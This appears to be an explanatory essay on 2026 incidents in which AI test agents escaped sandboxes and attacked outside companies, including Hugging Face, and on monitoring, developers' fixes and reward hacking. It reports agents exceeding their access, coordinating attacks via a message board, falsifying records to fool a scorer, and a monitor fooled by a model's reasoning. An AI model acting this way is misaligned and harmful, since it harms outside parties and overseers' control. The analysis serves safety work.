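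For Hugging Face, the incident was an attack. Its staff had to find the intruder, shut it out and replace the stolen credentials, as they would have done with a criminal gang, even if the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as one employee told Fortune (2026). Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked the agent to the break-in four days later.

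A safety engineer would see the incident as a failed assumption. The claim that the test couldn't hurt outsiders rested on the assumption that the agents couldn't reach any. That assumption was false once agents got onto the internet in May, which left the claim unsupported whatever the agents wanted. This view is the most useful for preventing another incident, because an engineer can act on it without first deciding whether a language model can have intentions.

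### Which assessment would have caught it

A security assessment that covered only outsiders would have missed the danger, because the agents started inside OpenAI's systems with credentials the company had given them. A safety assessment that covered only breakdowns and wrong answers would also have missed it. So would any assessment that begins when a developer prepares to release a model, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

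A hazard analysis that starts from losses, as STPA-Sec does, would have had a better chance of identifying this risk. It would begin by listing harm to an outside company as a loss. The analysts would then have to ask how an agent could reach such a company, which would lead them to examine every service the agent can access, including the software store, even if they hadn't predicted the particular flaw.

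The developer would still have to decide how skilled an attacker the sandbox must contain. But the developer can't know how good the model is at hacking before running the test, because the test is meant to measure that. The developer therefore has to build a sandbox in advance that is strong enough to contain a better hacker than expected.

Anthropic admits that its tests of the models' behaviour before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe. It had never run a test that couldn't be solved within the rules and gave conflicting signs of whether the environment was real.

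Better monitoring might have helped. OpenAI now uses software to read its models' written reasoning during training and tests, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. When Anthropic tried a similar monitor on its own incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress observed that Anthropic did not begin its search until two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

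The alert of 27 June is the strongest evidence that detection alone wasn't enough. OpenAI's security tool worked and people investigated, but they had no rule for stopping the test if an agent escaped its limits.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI's plan of August 2026 addresses that gap. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about a model is false. It noted that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is writing a procedure that states which teams must respond and who can halt a test. It has also removed the software store from the environment where the tests ran, put risky code behind two independent layers of network controls, and extended its alignment tests to models it uses only internally.

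Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. A filter now blocks an agent's attempt to escape before the action runs, and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the sandbox is sealed and that the exercise has a solution. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if somebody leaves the connection open, whereas a statement that there is no internet access would be false.

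Anthropic has since added a simulation modelled on the Mythos 5 incident to its tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The company is unsure how well the results apply to the real world, but 30% is high for a fault its engineers already know about.

AISI will now require a reason for giving agents internet access and will watch its tests as they run. It concluded that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits.

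### Ngo's case for a single category

People who work on AI risk usually separate misuse from misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its makers didn't intend. Richard Ngo, drawing on research he had done at OpenAI, proposed dropping this distinction in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a term for AI that can do most of what people can.)

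He argues that people will misuse AI agents by giving them a goal and leaving them to pursue it. A misused agent may then do exactly the same things as a misaligned one. If a criminal had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, they could have used the same credentials and exploited the same flaws, and the company would have needed the same defences.

Ngo also thinks the technical work overlaps. A developer has to monitor its users for misuse and its models for misalignment, and can do much of both with the same tools. A model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training. A message from one AI system that leads another to do harm resembles a jailbreak. The Hugging Face incident supports this last comparison, because agents that had been working on their own exercises read requests from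 other agents on the message board, and within hours many were attacking a company.

Ngo argues that for governments, who is involved matters more. States have built most of the worst biological weapons, and a state will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it, so someone who worries mainly about states might want more open-weight models, to help the defenders. People usually discuss biological weapons as a danger from terrorists, and conclude that developers shouldn't release such models. Ngo would therefore classify threats by the size and type of the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AI systems trying to seize power illegitimately, without asking who in the group is in charge.

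That definition fits these cases badly, because neither involves an attempt to seize power. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and the man with the chatbot wants one relative dead. But Ngo's technical argument, which is the stronger half of his case, doesn't depend on the definition.

### Why the cause still matters

The argument for keeping the distinction is that misuse and misalignment have different causes, so different measures prevent them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has separate headings for the company's work on protecting models from theft and sabotage, preventing people from using them dangerously, and ensuring that they don't cause harm on their own.

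When a poisoner misuses a chatbot, the developer can refuse the request, close the account or call the police. None of these would have helped with ExploitGym, where the request was legitimate and the user was the developer. OpenAI could instead have removed the 198 exercises that no model had ever solved. They were 22% of the 898 exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them, which would do nothing to stop a poisoner, would probably have prevented much of the trouble.

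The agents also responded to measures that a human attacker would ignore. In early experiments, OpenAI found that running them with the instructions and software from its customers' version could make them over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure.

Ngo's argument is most persuasive for sandboxes, which work the same way whatever the cause. But Anthropic points out that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". If a developer only strengthens the sandbox, the same model will keep trying to get past it. The distinction therefore matters more when engineers choose how to prevent failures than when they list what could go wrong.

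### How training finds rare flaws

A flaw that is too rare to matter by chance matters once an attacker looks for it. Some researchers argue that it also matters when an AI system has been trained by reward, because the system may look for such flaws even if it is not aiming to harm anyone.

Alice's checksum, which caught noise but not Eve, shows why. Suppose Eve is gone and a developer trains a program to carry messages from Alice to Bob, rewarding it whenever Bob accepts one. If the program often garbles messages, it can earn its reward either by learning to transmit them correctly or by learning to compute a new checksum for the garbled version. It may therefore defeat Bob's defence as thoroughly as Eve did, even without any hostility towards him.

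Reinforcement learning trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose a model attempts an exercise 10,000 times, and 5,000 attempts succeed honestly while one succeeds through a flaw in the test. The cheating attempt receives one of 5,001 rewards, so it has little influence on the model. But if the exercise is impossible to do honestly, the cheating attempt receives the only reward. Training then strengthens cheating, even though it happened only once in 10,000 attempts.

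OpenAI told one agent in training to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the software and received full reward. In one of the training runs behind the internal research model, agents improperly probed their surroundings more often as training went on.

Anthropic researchers trained a model on 80 real training exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. Before this training, the model didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce attacker-like behaviour, though the researchers chose the exercises for their flaws, and an ordinary training run contains far fewer flawed exercises.

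Running many agents after training makes the problem worse. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and the longer an agent could work on its exercise, the more likely it was to join the message board. Only one agent had to find each flaw, since it could tell the others. A developer in this position needs to know the worst that any agent could do with the available flaws, as in the minimax approach, because the average agent's behaviour is weak evidence of that worst case.

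### Whether to treat a model as an opponent

A developer can consider the worst case without believing that the model is an enemy. A human attacker has his own aims before he meets the defender, and he studies the defence to beat it. A model gets its tendencies from training that the developer controls, and by default it has no reason to oppose the developer. People who make this argument in reply to security engineers worry that habits of thought suited to dealing with criminals will lead developers to misread their own models.

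One habit from security engineering is to treat good behaviour as a possible trick. A security engineer has reason to distrust an employee who may be a spy, however helpful he seems. But if a developer applies the same suspicion to a model, no observation can count in the model's favour, and the developer loses a way to tell whether the training is working. Another habit is to regard a single break as proof that a defence is worthless. If better training cuts the share of runs in which a model acts harmfully from 80% to 30%, a security engineer may call both versions broken, but the developer has learned which changes help.

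The incidents partly support this reply. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their exercises or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, but METR found that in the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, and said so in their reasoning.

The opposing evidence is mainly what the models did when they had reason to stop. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined an attack they recognised as wrong. Anthropic's internal research model did stop, but when researchers reran it from earlier points in the attack, it usually continued. Knowing that such a model has no malicious intent does little to help the company it attacks.

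How a developer should treat a model can therefore depend on what the developer is deciding. When designing a sandbox, it is safer to assume the model is a skilled and determined intruder, because a mistake could injure somebody outside. The same assumption can do harm when writing the model's instructions, because a security engineer would hesitate to tell an intruder which systems are off limits. Yet Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that it was unauthorised. Stating the limits in the instructions would have been worthwhile for that model, but Mythos 5 would have needed technical barriers as well.
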